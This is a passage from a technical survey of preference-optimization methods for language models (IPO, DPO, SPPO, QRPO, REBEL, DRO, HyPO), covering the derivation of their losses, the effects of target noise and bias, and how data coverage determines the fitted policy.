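$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\left[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

p(y ≻ y′|x) is the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. The reward of a response y is the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′|x)) over opponents y′ drawn from μ.

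One choice of Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which equals r(x, y) − r(x, y′) under the Bradley–Terry model. Averaging over y′ subtracts the same number from every response's reward, which leaves the tilted policy unchanged. RLHF and DPO are therefore special cases of ΨPO. But log-odds grow without limit as p approaches 1. Raising a preference probability from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, about as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.67.

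IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(p) = p, so the reward is the win rate against μ:

$$w(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\left[p(y\succ y'\mid x)\right].$$

The rest follows the same steps as REBEL. Write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio of y and h(y, y′) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) for the gap between two log-ratios. The tilted policy then satisfies

$$h(y,y')=\frac{w(y)-w(y')}{\beta}$$

for every pair, and the loss is the average squared violation of this equation:

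$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(h(y,y')-\frac{w(y)-w(y')}{\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

Azar and colleagues prove that the tilted policy is the only minimum of the loss if μ and π_ref can produce the same responses. However, the loss cannot be used yet because the win rates are unknown. A typical dataset records only one choice per pair.

### Replacing two win rates with one label

Let I be 1 if the annotator prefers y to y′ and 0 otherwise. IPO puts I in place of w(y) − w(y′):

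$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(h(y,y')-\frac{I}{\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

Azar and colleagues prove that the two losses differ only by a constant that does not depend on π. This holds even though the average of I for any single pair is p(y ≻ y′), which generally differs from w(y) − w(y′).

The proof expands both squares. Both losses contain h², and the squared targets do not depend on π, so it remains to show that the average of h · I equals the average of h · (w(y) − w(y′)).

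Take the product with I first. With y fixed, the average of I over y′ is w(y). With y′ fixed, the average of I over y is 1 − w(y′), the probability that y′ loses. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[h\,I]=\mathbb{E}[\ell(y)\,w(y)]-\mathbb{E}[\ell(y')\,(1-w(y'))]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(2w(y)-1)\,\ell(y)\big].$$

The last step renames y′ as y. The product with the win rates is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h\,(w(y)-w(y'))\big]=2\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(y)\,w(y)]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(y)]\,\mathbb{E}[w(y)].$$

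The average win rate of μ against itself is ½, so this also equals the average of (2w(y) − 1)ℓ(y), which completes the proof.

The proof uses the independence of y and y′ twice. The average of I for a fixed y equals w(y) only if the choice of y′ does not depend on y, and the last formula splits the average of a product into a product of averages. The proof also assumes that both responses come from the same distribution. Otherwise, the renaming fails and the average win rate need not be ½.

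Each recorded choice can enter the loss twice, once in each order. With the preferred response first, the label is 1 and the target is 1/β. With the rejected response first, the label is 0 and the target is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

$$\tfrac12\left[\left(h-\tfrac1\beta\right)^2+h^2\right]=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+\frac{1}{4\beta^2},\qquad h=h(y_w,y_l).$$

This is the source of IPO's fixed target of 1/(2β). Using both orders also reduces the variance of the loss.

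Identical targets can produce different fitted gaps. Suppose three responses are equally likely under μ and annotators always rank C above B and B above A. Every pair has a target of 1/(2β), but no policy can match all three targets, because the gap between C and A is the sum of the other two gaps. The least-squares fit gives a gap of 1/(3β) between neighbours and 2/(3β) between C and A. These gaps equal the differences between the win rates of C, B and A (5/6, 1/2 and 1/6), divided by β.

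If developers generate all three responses for each prompt and keep only the best and the worst, the data contain only the pair C and A, and the fitted gap between them is 1/(2β) instead of 2/(3β). Keeping the best and worst of several samples is common, but the proof does not cover it.

### Bounded and unbounded targets

Consider two responses, y₁ and y₂, equally likely under both μ and π_ref. If annotators prefer y₁ with probability p, their win rates are ¼ + p/2 and ¾ − p/2, which differ by p − ½. IPO's gap is therefore (p − ½)/β, and DPO's is log(p/(1 − p))/β. The table also gives the fitted probability of y₁.

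| | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at p = 0.8 | 0.3/β | 1.386/β |
| Gap at p = 1 | 0.5/β | infinite |
| Probability of y₁ at p = 0.8, β = 1 | 0.574 | 0.800 |
| Probability of y₁ at p = 1, β = 1 | 0.622 | 1 |
| Probability of y₁ at p = 0.8, β = 0.1 | 0.953 | 0.999999 |
| Probability of y₁ at p = 1, β = 0.1 | 0.993 | 1 |

When p = 1, DPO's optimum puts all probability on y₁ for every β, so the KL penalty has no effect. With IPO, a larger β always keeps the policy closer to the reference.

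Few preferences are truly unanimous, but small samples often make them look so. If the true preference for y₁ is 0.8, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. With a single annotator, the observed preference is always 0 or 1. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* warns against treating one person's choice as a certain preference, since estimating the probability takes more samples. DPO's loss on a pair with one label is minimized at an infinite gap. IPO's target for that pair is 0.5/β, which is also too large if the true preference is 0.8, but the error is finite. If later annotators disagree, the average target moves towards the correct 0.3/β.

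Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF avoids infinite reward gaps by accident. In theory, a reward model fitted to unanimous labels would make the gap between the preferred and rejected responses infinite, but regularisation keeps it finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. In practice, developers also stop DPO's training early, which limits the gap in a similar way.

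In one experiment, Azar and colleagues trained on three labels comparing three responses. The first response beat the other two, and the second beat the third. They ran each setting ten times, for 18,000 gradient steps each time. With DPO, the probability of the first response approached 1 at every β they tried. By contrast, the exact IPO solution with a uniform reference policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at β = 1, and 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001 at β = 0.1.

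A second experiment, with four responses whose preferences contain a cycle, is less convincing. The first response beats the second 99 per cent of the time, and the fourth beats each of the others 75 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, Azar and colleagues report that IPO favours the fourth response and DPO the first, a difference they attribute to the 99 per cent preference. But if all pairs are equally common and the reference policy is uniform, setting the gradient of DPO's loss to zero shows that its exact minimum also ranks the responses by win rate. The fourth response has a win rate of 0.69 and the first 0.50, so both losses should rank the fourth first. The reported difference probably comes from the sampling or the training.

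All these experiments store one number per response, and Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to later work. A bounded target can also be very large. At β = 0.1, IPO's gap of 5 means training should multiply the ratio between the two probabilities by about 148. At β = 0.01, the factor is about 5 × 10^21. But these factors apply to whole responses, and over 200 tokens a gap of 5 averages only 0.025 per token.

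### Noise and cost

A single label is the noisiest of the three targets. If 80 per cent of annotators prefer y₁, the label has a standard deviation of 0.4, which is larger than the correct difference of 0.3 between the win rates. But a single label needs only one judgement per pair, and large collections of such labels already exist.

SPPO estimates a response's win rate by averaging several comparisons. Suppose the better response always wins and a response has a true win rate of 0.8. With K = 5 samples, its estimated win rate has a standard deviation of 0.16. The estimate is also slightly biased, with an average of 0.74, because one of the five comparisons compares the response with itself and counts as ½. This bias shrinks every target towards zero by a fifth, which has the same effect as multiplying β by 1.25.

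Comparing every response with all K takes K² calls to the judge per prompt. K(K − 1)/2 calls are enough if the judge gives consistent answers in both orders and developers skip comparing a response with itself. For K = 5 and 20,000 prompts, the full K² comparisons take 500,000 calls, whereas a reward model needs 100,000 to score the same responses. The difference matters little if the judge is as small as PairRM, but using a large language model as the judge could cost more than the rest of the training.

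| Target | Largest possible gap in log-ratios | Random noise | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label (IPO) | 1/(2β) for a single pair | Standard deviation up to 0.5 | One per pair |
| Win rate from K samples (SPPO) | 1/β | About 0.16 for K = 5 and a win rate of 0.8 | K² per prompt |
| Quantile reward (QRPO) | 1/β | At most 0.16 with ten reference samples | One score per training response and per reference sample |
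| Reward-model score (REBEL, DRO) | No limit | None if the model always gives the same score | One per response |

A reward model usually gives the same response the same score each time, so the target has no random noise. But reward models don't share a common scale. In the chat experiments of Matrenok and colleagues, the Llama model's average score from the reward model ArmoRM was 0.15 before training and 0.20 after QRPO. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.05 in raw reward corresponds to a gap of 0.5 in the log-ratios. Another reward model might score the same two sets of responses 1 and 6, which would make the gap 50. Developers therefore have to tune β again for each reward model, whereas win rates and quantile rewards always lie between 0 and 1. The fixed range also limits the damage when a reward model gives one response a score that is far too high.

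Scores also cannot represent choices that form a cycle. Wu and colleagues cite psychological research from 1969 in which people's choices were inconsistent in this way, and a 2023 experiment in which predicting preferences directly was more accurate than using a Bradley–Terry reward model. They conclude that training should use preference probabilities. Developers can do this without adopting SPPO's constant of ½, because the choice of target is independent of the treatment of Z. For example, REBEL can regress on differences in win rates, in which case Z cancels and the method closely resembles SPPO.

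### Random noise and systematic error

Squared loss tolerates random noise in the target. Let f be the model's prediction, m the correct target and ε the noise. If the noise averages zero for every prompt and response, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-m-\varepsilon)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[(f-m)^2\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon^2\right].$$

The last term does not depend on f, so the noise leaves the best prediction unchanged. QRPO can therefore use a quantile estimated from a single reference response, and IPO needs only one label per pair.

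Matrenok and colleagues choose squared loss for a different reason. They argue that the noise is likely to be normally distributed because of the central limit theorem, and least squares is the natural method for normal noise. This argument is weak for their best models, which used only one or three reference responses per prompt. But the equation above only requires the noise to average zero, whether or not it is normal.

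The equation describes the case of unlimited data. In a real dataset most responses appear only once, so averaging out the noise in the targets depends on the network making similar predictions for similar responses. A network that memorises each target also memorises its noise. Noisier targets therefore require more data or fewer passes over it.

More data does not remove systematic error. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score of every long answer regardless of quality. The regression target then includes the extra 0.5, and an exact fit at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a long answer by about 148. Similarly, averaging many annotators removes their individual inconsistencies but preserves any preference they share for confident or flattering answers.

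### Length bias after converting scores to labels

Matrenok and colleagues' chat experiments suggest that converting scores to labels can itself introduce a systematic error. The scores came from ArmoRM, a reward model trained to counteract the common preference for long answers. QRPO and REBEL used the scores directly, while DPO and SimPO used them only to decide which of two responses was better.

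Matrenok and colleagues took each method's best Llama model on the Magpie-Air dataset and compared the length of each test answer with its implicit reward, which is β times its log-ratio. They measured length relative to the reference model's answers to the same prompt, so that prompts calling for long answers would not distort the result. Longer answers had higher implicit rewards under both DPO and SimPO, even though SimPO's answers were shorter on average than DPO's. QRPO and REBEL showed no clear trend.

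Matrenok and colleagues offer their explanation as a conjecture, but a simple example shows how labels could bring the bias back. Suppose the longer answer wins 60 per cent of comparisons by 0.001 points, and the shorter answer wins the other 40 per cent by 0.01 points. The shorter answer scores 0.0034 points higher on average, so a regression on scores favours short answers. The labels record only that longer answers win more often, so IPO and DPO would favour long ones.

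The evidence for this explanation is limited. The comparison uses one model per method, and the models differ in their settings as well as their targets. A model with a flat trend can still write long answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, correcting for length lowered the win rates of the QRPO and DPO models from this comparison by 5.9 and 6.0 points respectively, so length helped both almost equally. For the Llama models trained on UltraFeedback, the correction lowered QRPO's win rate by 15.8 points but raised DPO's by 5.1. Using scores may remove one cause of long answers, but others remain.

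### Overconfident win rates

Win rates have their own systematic error if the judge is overconfident. In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far PairRM's estimated win rates were from ½ for pairs of responses of varying similarity. Two responses that say nearly the same thing should have win rates close to ½, but PairRM often gave one of them a clear win even when their similarity exceeded 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

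Running PairRM again on the same pair does not help, because its output is the same each time. If its choice between near-duplicates is arbitrary, the errors may cancel across many prompts, but until they do, they cause large, meaningless updates.

S-SPPO moves each estimated win rate ŵ towards ½ according to the similarity S of the two training responses:

$$\hat w_c=\tfrac12+(1-S)\left(\hat w-\tfrac12\right).$$

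A separate text encoder with 22.7 million parameters turns each response into a vector. The similarity S is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, or zero if that is negative. If the estimated win rate is 0.9, a similarity of 0.5 gives a corrected win rate of 0.7, and a similarity of 0.95 gives 0.52. With SPPO's β of 0.001, correcting the win rate from 0.9 to 0.52 reduces the target log-ratio from 400 to 20.

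S-SPPO also adds a loss term that pushes apart the trained model's internal representations of the two responses. Chen and colleagues include it because they worry that many targets near ½ would leave the model unable to tell responses apart.

They repeated SPPO's three rounds of training with the same prompts and judge, and with five samples per prompt. The table gives the results after the last round. The AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected.

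| Benchmark | Mistral-7B, SPPO | Mistral-7B, S-SPPO | Llama-3-8B, SPPO | Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 28.5 | 30.8 | 38.8 | 41.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 23.3 | 23.9 | 29.8 | 31.5 |
| MT-Bench | 7.59 | 7.66 | 7.93 | 8.22 |

After the first round, S-SPPO scored slightly lower than SPPO on AlpacaEval for both models, so its advantage appeared only in later rounds. On Arena-Hard, the Llama model trained with SPPO fell from 31.0 to 29.8 over the three rounds, while the one trained with S-SPPO rose from 30.0 to 31.5. The correction adds about five seconds to a 66-minute round, 49 minutes of which are spent generating and judging responses.

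To measure the effect of each change separately, Chen and colleagues trained the Llama model with each one alone. They used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, which gives higher scores than the judge in the table. The length-corrected AlpacaEval score was 44.8 with neither change, 46.2 with corrected win rates, 45.2 with the representation term and 47.5 with both. Replacing the encoder with two larger ones in turn gave scores of 46.9 and 47.7.

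These results fit the explanation that overconfident targets harm training, but they do not establish it. The correction shrinks every target and makes those for similar pairs the smallest. Shrinking all targets equally might bring the same benefit, and the comparison of the two changes does not test this. The SPPO scores also come from the original paper or its published models, so a difference of one or two points could partly reflect training details.

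The encoder also measures similarity poorly in some subjects. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may look almost identical because they differ by a single minus sign, even though only one is correct. S-SPPO would then nearly erase a useful signal, but would not reverse it, because the corrected win rate stays on the same side of ½. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, S-SPPO's models did about as well as SPPO's, scoring 78.9 against 78.2 per cent for Llama and 44.2 against 44.0 per cent for Mistral. Chen and colleagues recommend the method only for general chat.

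The same training setup makes SPPO's lead over IPO harder to interpret. For a fair comparison, the IPO models used the same pairs as SPPO, the best and worst of five samples according to PairRM. The label-substitution proof assumes that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, and these were not. IPO's decline over three rounds may therefore reflect the choice of pairs as well as the target.

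### When a perfect fit leaves the preferred response less likely

Fitting IPO's target exactly does not always make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. The target specifies how far the balance between the two responses should move, and the final balance also depends on where it started:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{1}{2\beta}.$$

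If the first term on the right is below −1/(2β), the rejected response remains more likely than the preferred one even at zero loss. At β = 0.1, this happens whenever the rejected response was more than 148 times as likely as the preferred one before training.

Such large ratios are common when responses differ in length, because every extra token lowers a response's probability. If each extra token lowers it by a factor of e on average, a preferred response that is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one starts out about 500 million times less likely. IPO would need a β below 0.025 to make the preferred response more likely.

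Models trained with DPO and RLHF also leave many pairs in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports that most of the models it tested ranked fewer than 60 per cent of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. When Pythia-2.8B was at its lowest validation loss under DPO, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. One 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO ranked 42 per cent of pairs correctly, while the calculated accuracy of an exact DPO fit was between 90 and 100 per cent, depending on β. DPO's unbounded gaps help an exact fit because a nearly unanimous preference can overcome any disadvantage in the reference policy. IPO limits the gap on a single pair to 1/(2β), so it cannot overcome a large enough disadvantage.

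A wrong order is not necessarily a mistake, because the KL-penalised objective gives weight to the reference policy, and its exact optimum can also leave a better response less likely than a worse one. In the three-response example with β = 2, if A's reference probability were 0.6 and C's were 0.1, A would remain more likely than C despite its lower reward. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* suggests giving each pair its own margin, large enough to outweigh the reference probabilities. That would correct the order, but the result would no longer be the tilted policy for win rates. Long preferred answers would also tend to get the largest margins, because the reference policy gives them the lowest probabilities.

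## Which data determine the fitted policy

Azar et al. and Richemond et al. each prove that their loss has only one minimum, the tilted policy. Both proofs assume that the sampling distribution μ and the reference policy can produce the same responses. No finite dataset contains every text a language model could write, so in practice many different policies fit the data equally well.

### Why IPO's loss has a single minimum

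Theorem 2 of Azar and colleagues concerns the form of IPO's loss that contains win rates. Suppose μ and π_ref can produce the same set of responses, and consider only policies that can also produce exactly that set. Then the loss has one minimum, whether local or global, and it is the tilted policy. The proof has four steps:

1. The loss is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. The tilted policy makes every square zero, so it is a global minimum.
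2. Give each response y a score s(y), and let the policy's probabilities be proportional to exp(s(y)). Every policy under consideration has this form. The gap between two log-ratios is then s(y) − s(y′) − log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)), because the sum that normalises the probabilities cancels.
3. The loss is therefore a quadratic function of the scores, with quadratic part $\sum_{y,y'}\mu(y)\mu(y')(s(y)-s(y'))^2$. This sum is never negative, so the loss is convex and every local minimum is also a global one.
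4. Starting from the minimum, a change in the scores leaves the loss the same only if it adds the same number to every score. Such a change multiplies every exp(s(y)) by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The policy stays the same, so no other policy reaches the minimum.

Step 1 uses the assumption because the tilted policy can produce exactly the responses that π_ref can, so the tilted policy is among the policies under consideration only if μ can produce those responses too. Step 4 uses the assumption again because μ(y)μ(y′) must be positive for every pair. If μ never produces response C, C's score does not appear in the sum, so changing that score alters the policy but not the loss.

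The proof gives every response its own score. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not ensure that gradient descent finds the minimum.

### Why DRO's loss has a single minimum

Theorem 1 of Richemond and colleagues is about the policy and the baseline together. The tilted policy and V(x) = β log Z(x) always minimise the loss. If μ and π_ref can produce the same responses to every prompt, no other combination does. The proof runs as follows:

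1. The loss is an average of squares and equals zero at the tilted policy with V = β log Z.
2. Any other minimum must also have zero loss. Its residual must therefore be zero for every response that μ can produce.
3. Because μ and π_ref can produce the same responses, the residual is zero for every response that π_ref can produce. Solving for the policy gives π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / exp(V(x)/β) for all of them.
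4. The probabilities must sum to 1, so exp(V(x)/β) must equal Z(x), and the policy is the tilted policy.

Step 3 uses the assumption. If μ does not cover some responses, the formula holds only for those it does cover, and their probabilities must sum to at most 1 rather than exactly 1. This sets a lower limit on V but no upper limit.

### Every response must belong to one linked group

The theorems are about a distribution μ whose samples eventually compare every pair of responses. A finite dataset compares only some pairs, so the quadratic part of the loss has terms only for those pairs. We can see what the data determine by drawing each response to a prompt as a point and linking two points if the data compare those responses.

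Zero loss on a comparison between two responses fixes the ratio of their probabilities. These ratios multiply, so if the data compare A with B and B with C, they also determine the ratio of A to C. A prompt with n possible responses therefore needs only n − 1 comparisons, provided that they connect all the responses.

If the links divide the responses into two separate groups, the loss doesn't determine how much total probability each group gets. Multiplying every probability in one group by the same number and rescaling the other group to keep the total at 1 leaves the loss unchanged. With k groups, k − 1 numbers remain free for each prompt. A response that appears in no comparison is a group of its own. Zero loss therefore identifies the tilted policy only if all the responses that π_ref can produce belong to the same group.

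Large datasets can fail this condition in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose annotators compare two answers from an old model or two from a new one, but never one from each. The fit then determines the relative probabilities of answers from the same model, but not whether training should move probability from the old model's answers to the new one's. Gao and colleagues' chat experiment had five responses per prompt, but each round trained on only the best and the worst, which gives one link per prompt.

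DRO doesn't use pairs, but all the scored responses to a prompt share one baseline, V(x), so zero loss fixes the ratio of the policy's probabilities for any two of them. It doesn't fix the ratio between a scored response and one that is missing from the data.

### When one response is missing

Suppose the data for the three-response example compare only A and B, whose rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 1, B's log-ratio must exceed A's by 1. This fixes the ratio of A's probability to B's at 0.38 to 0.62 but does not constrain C's probability. All four policies in the table below have zero loss. The table also gives the baseline V at which DRO's loss is zero, and the KL-penalised objective J for two possible rewards of C.

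| A | B | C | V | J if C's reward is 2 | J if C's reward is −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.380 | 0.620 | 0.000 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| 0.304 | 0.496 | 0.200 | 0.498 | 0.799 | −1.607 |
| 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.027 | 1.027 | −5.321 |
| 0.038 | 0.062 | 0.900 | 2.577 | 0.704 | −10.096 |

If C's reward is 2, the policy in the third row is the tilted policy. If C's reward is −10, the policy in the first row is correct, and the one in the third is far worse than the untrained model, for which J is −1.7. The training loss is the same in both cases because the data contain no information about C.

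### A known constant determines only the unseen total

Methods that use a known value of β log Z(x), such as QRPO, can rule out more of these policies because that value depends on C's reward and so supplies the information missing from the data. If C's reward is 2, the correct V is 1.027, and only the policy in the third row has zero loss. If the reward is −10, the correct V is 0.274, and only the policy in the first row has zero loss.

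A known constant supplies only one number per prompt, so it fixes the total probability of the unseen responses but not how the policy divides that probability among them. Suppose the data contain only C, with a reward of 2, and V is fixed at 1.027. C's probability must then be 0.529, which leaves 0.471 for A and B. The correct split is 0.179 for A and 0.292 for B. Giving all 0.471 to A also has zero loss, but it lowers the average reward from 1.350 to 1.058.

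When DRO learns V from data on A and B only, it can reach zero loss at any V of 0.274 or more, so the data do not determine even the total probability of A and B.

In a real language model, the total helps very little. A 200-token response with an average probability of 0.6 per token has a probability of about 10^−44. Even a million such responses account for almost none of the probability, whatever the value of Z.

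### What decides the unseen probabilities

The probabilities of unseen responses depend on how the model generalises and when training stops, because the loss does not determine them. Suppose the model's parameters force C's log-ratio to exceed B's by as much as B's exceeds A's. Comparing A with B then also determines C's probability, and the fitted policy is the one in the third row of the table. That policy matches the target if C's reward is 2, but gives C far too much probability if its reward is −10.

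*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which such extrapolation succeeds. Three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and both the reward and the policy's scores are linear in these features. The reference policy is uniform. The responses have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, but the data compare only the first two. (The paper prints the reward weights the other way round, apparently by mistake.) With β = 1, an exact fit gives the third response a probability of 0.989. Both responses in the data become less likely, which is correct here.

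With linear features, the data determine the fitted policy if the feature differences of the compared pairs can be combined to give the feature difference between any two responses, even when the comparisons don't link every response. Gao and colleagues note that REBEL with linear features is ordinary linear regression, and that its error is typically proportional to the number of features divided by the number of records. No small set of features is known to capture the quality of text.

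Song and colleagues tested both cases in simulations. In the first, they created 100 responses with 16 features each and generated 10,000 preference labels for pairs among the first 50. Under both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model, the preferred responses in the data became less likely, while the best response, which was not in the data, became more likely. In the second, they gave each of 500 responses a separate score and a random reward, and used all the pairs among the first 250. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses even though the data contained no information about their rewards.

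Early stopping limits the damage because training starts at the reference policy. If each response has its own score, gradient descent on the pair of A and B leaves C's score unchanged and ends at the policy in the second row of the table. C keeps its original probability, which is cautious but not necessarily correct. In a network with shared parameters, unseen responses can drift further with more passes over the data. Song and colleagues trained DPO for five passes over the TL;DR Reddit summarisation data and found that the excess passes moved the policy further from the reference.

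### Support and coverage

A response is in the support of μ if μ can produce it at all, and its coverage is how often μ does so. With limited data, coverage matters more. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text some probability, so the support condition usually holds in theory. But a response with a probability of one in ten million will almost certainly not appear in a dataset of 60,000 records.

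Song and colleagues construct a case in which the support is complete and the fit is nearly perfect, yet the policy is useless. The policy's implicit reward is correct for every response except one, which has a reference probability of 1/n⁴ and an implicit reward that is too high by n. With n = 100, the average squared error under π_ref is only 0.0001. But at β = 1 the error multiplies that response's weight by e^100, so the policy produces it almost every time.

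A coverage coefficient measures this risk. Let e(y) be the error in the predicted reward of a response, and let ε be the average of e(y)² under μ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under another policy π satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,|e(y)|=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,|e(y)|\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right]\varepsilon}.$$

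The expectation under the last square root is the average coverage coefficient of π. Some theorems use the maximum of π(y)/μ(y) instead, which is at least as large. In the three-response example, with data from the reference policy, the tilted policy has an average of 1.75 and a maximum of 2.65. If μ produced C only once in 10,000 draws, the average would be about 2,800. The same training error could then cause an error up to 40 times as large under the tilted policy.

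Covering every policy is much harder than covering only the tilted policy. A policy that always gives the response that is rarest under μ has a coefficient of 1 divided by that response's probability. With 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, at least one has a probability of 10^−470 or less, so the coefficient for covering every policy is at least 10^470. For the tilted policy, if rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference policy is correct with probability p, the largest ratio of π* to π_ref is about 1/p when β is small. This is 5 for a problem the reference policy solves 20 per cent of the time, and 100 for one it solves 1 per cent of the time.

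### REBEL can compete with any covered policy

Gao and colleagues use the maximum ratio. Their Theorem 1 assumes that in every round the regression's average squared error is at most ε on new pairs from the training distribution, with one response from the current policy π_t and one from the base distribution μ. After T rounds with a suitable β, at least one of the fitted policies, call it π̂, satisfies

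$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]\;\le\;O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac1T}+\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi'(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}}\right)$$

for every policy π′. REBEL can therefore do nearly as well as any policy that μ covers, if the regression is accurate and there are enough rounds. The data need not cover all policies.

In each pair, the response from μ covers the policy π′ that REBEL is meant to match, while the response from π_t covers the current policy so that training can correct errors in the model's current responses. Without the response from π_t, the bound could grow with the number of possible responses.

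The guarantee is more useful for choosing data than for predicting results. Making its first term ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds. The guarantee also applies only to the training reward, so a policy can satisfy it and still perform badly if the reward function is wrong.

Gao and colleagues also allow the response from π_t to come from another distribution that covers π_t, which adds another coverage coefficient to the bound. They use this to justify training on the best and worst of five samples. The best of five is a good choice for μ because it produces top responses up to five times as often as π_t does, but the worst of five covers π_t poorly. If scores have no ties, a response at the 90th percentile is 2,000 times less likely to be the worst of five than to be a single draw from π_t, and one at the 99th percentile is 20 million times less likely. The best-of-five samples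 do include good responses, so a sharper analysis might give a better bound, but the published theorem explains little of that experiment's success.

### Why offline fitting needs stronger coverage

Song and colleagues compare offline methods such as DPO and IPO with the form of RLHF that trains a reward model and then optimises the policy on fresh samples. They draw the data from the reference policy and measure success by J.

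In a counterexample for DPO, the reference policy π_ref can produce y₁ and y₂ but gives y₃ zero probability. Suppose DPO learns implicit rewards for y₁ and y₂ that are both slightly too low. The fitted policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂ then sum to slightly less than 1, and the rest goes to y₃. This makes the KL divergence infinite and J minus infinity, however small the training error.

The counterexample for IPO works even with zero error. If y₁ and y₂ are equally likely under π_ref and annotators prefer y₁ with probability 0.8, minimizing the loss at β = 1 sets the gap between their log-ratios to 0.3. (Song and colleagues' proof gives this gap as p/β, whereas IPO's loss gives (p − ½)/β, but the argument works with either.) The policies (0.574, 0.426, 0) and (0.057, 0.043, 0.900) then minimize the loss equally well.

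These examples are consistent with the uniqueness theorems, even though the data come from π_ref and the two supports are identical. Both uniqueness proofs rule out policies that give probability to responses π_ref cannot produce. Azar and colleagues exclude such policies by definition, and Richemond and colleagues exclude them implicitly by assuming that a policy's probabilities sum to 1 over the responses π_ref can produce. A real reference model gives y₃ a tiny probability instead of zero, so the KL penalty is finite but still very large. If π_ref(y₃) were 10^−40, a policy that produced y₃ 90 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence from π_ref of over 80.

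Song and colleagues also prove guarantees for both approaches. DPO's shortfall in J is at most proportional to C√ε, where C is the largest ratio of any policy to π_ref and ε is the average squared error of DPO's implicit reward. For RLHF, C need only be the largest ratio among policies within a certain KL divergence of π_ref. This smaller set is enough because they assume the reward model's outputs lie between −R′ and R′, which keeps the exact optimum within a KL divergence of 2R′/β from π_ref. For R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, that bound is 20.

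Much of the difference between the two guarantees depends on this assumption. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model's score for y₃ were unbounded. They consider a bound realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas nothing comparable limits DPO's implicit reward.

A limit on the KL divergence also allows large errors. A policy with a KL divergence of only 1 can give 10 per cent of its probability to a response that π_ref produces about once in 570,000 draws. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient can therefore grow exponentially, and assume it is reasonably small.

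### Sampling from the policy being trained

Fresh samples correct the problem where it does the most harm, because a policy often samples the responses to which it gives high probability. Suppose training on A and B has produced the policy in the last row of the table, which answers C 90 per cent of the time. Then 18 per cent of new pairs will link C to A or B. If C's reward is −10, the next round of training will make C much less likely.

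This remedy requires a way to score new responses, so a developer who has only a log of users' ratings can't use it. The scores must also be right. A reward model trained on comparisons of A and B has to extrapolate to C, just as the policy did, and any errors it makes will be in the scores of the fresh samples.

Fresh samples also help only with responses that the current policy can find. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) addresses this with an additional sampler. The paper assumes that preferences depend on a fixed list of features, and it designs the sampler to keep the uncertainty about those features low. Training mixes responses from this sampler and the current policy. The first fit is then accurate enough to give a policy with good coverage, and that policy's samples make the next fit accurate near the optimum. Developers can compute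 the extra sampler once before training, whereas an earlier method recomputes its exploration policy after every round and needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of features. The result is hard to apply directly to a large language model because it depends on known features.

### Adding an explicit KL term

Song and colleagues propose a less demanding remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It keeps DPO's loss on the offline pairs and adds a penalty λ KL(π‖π_ref), which it estimates from fresh responses sampled from π. These responses need no labels or rewards, because the penalty depends only on their probabilities under π and π_ref.

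In the three-response example with data on A and B, a very small penalty of this kind selects (0.296, 0.483, 0.220), the zero-loss policy closest to the reference. This excludes the policy that answers C 90 per cent of the time. However, like the supervised term of Jiang and colleagues, the penalty keeps an unseen response near its original probability regardless of its reward.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR with Pythia models. The table shows the win rate judged by GPT-4 and the KL divergence from the reference.

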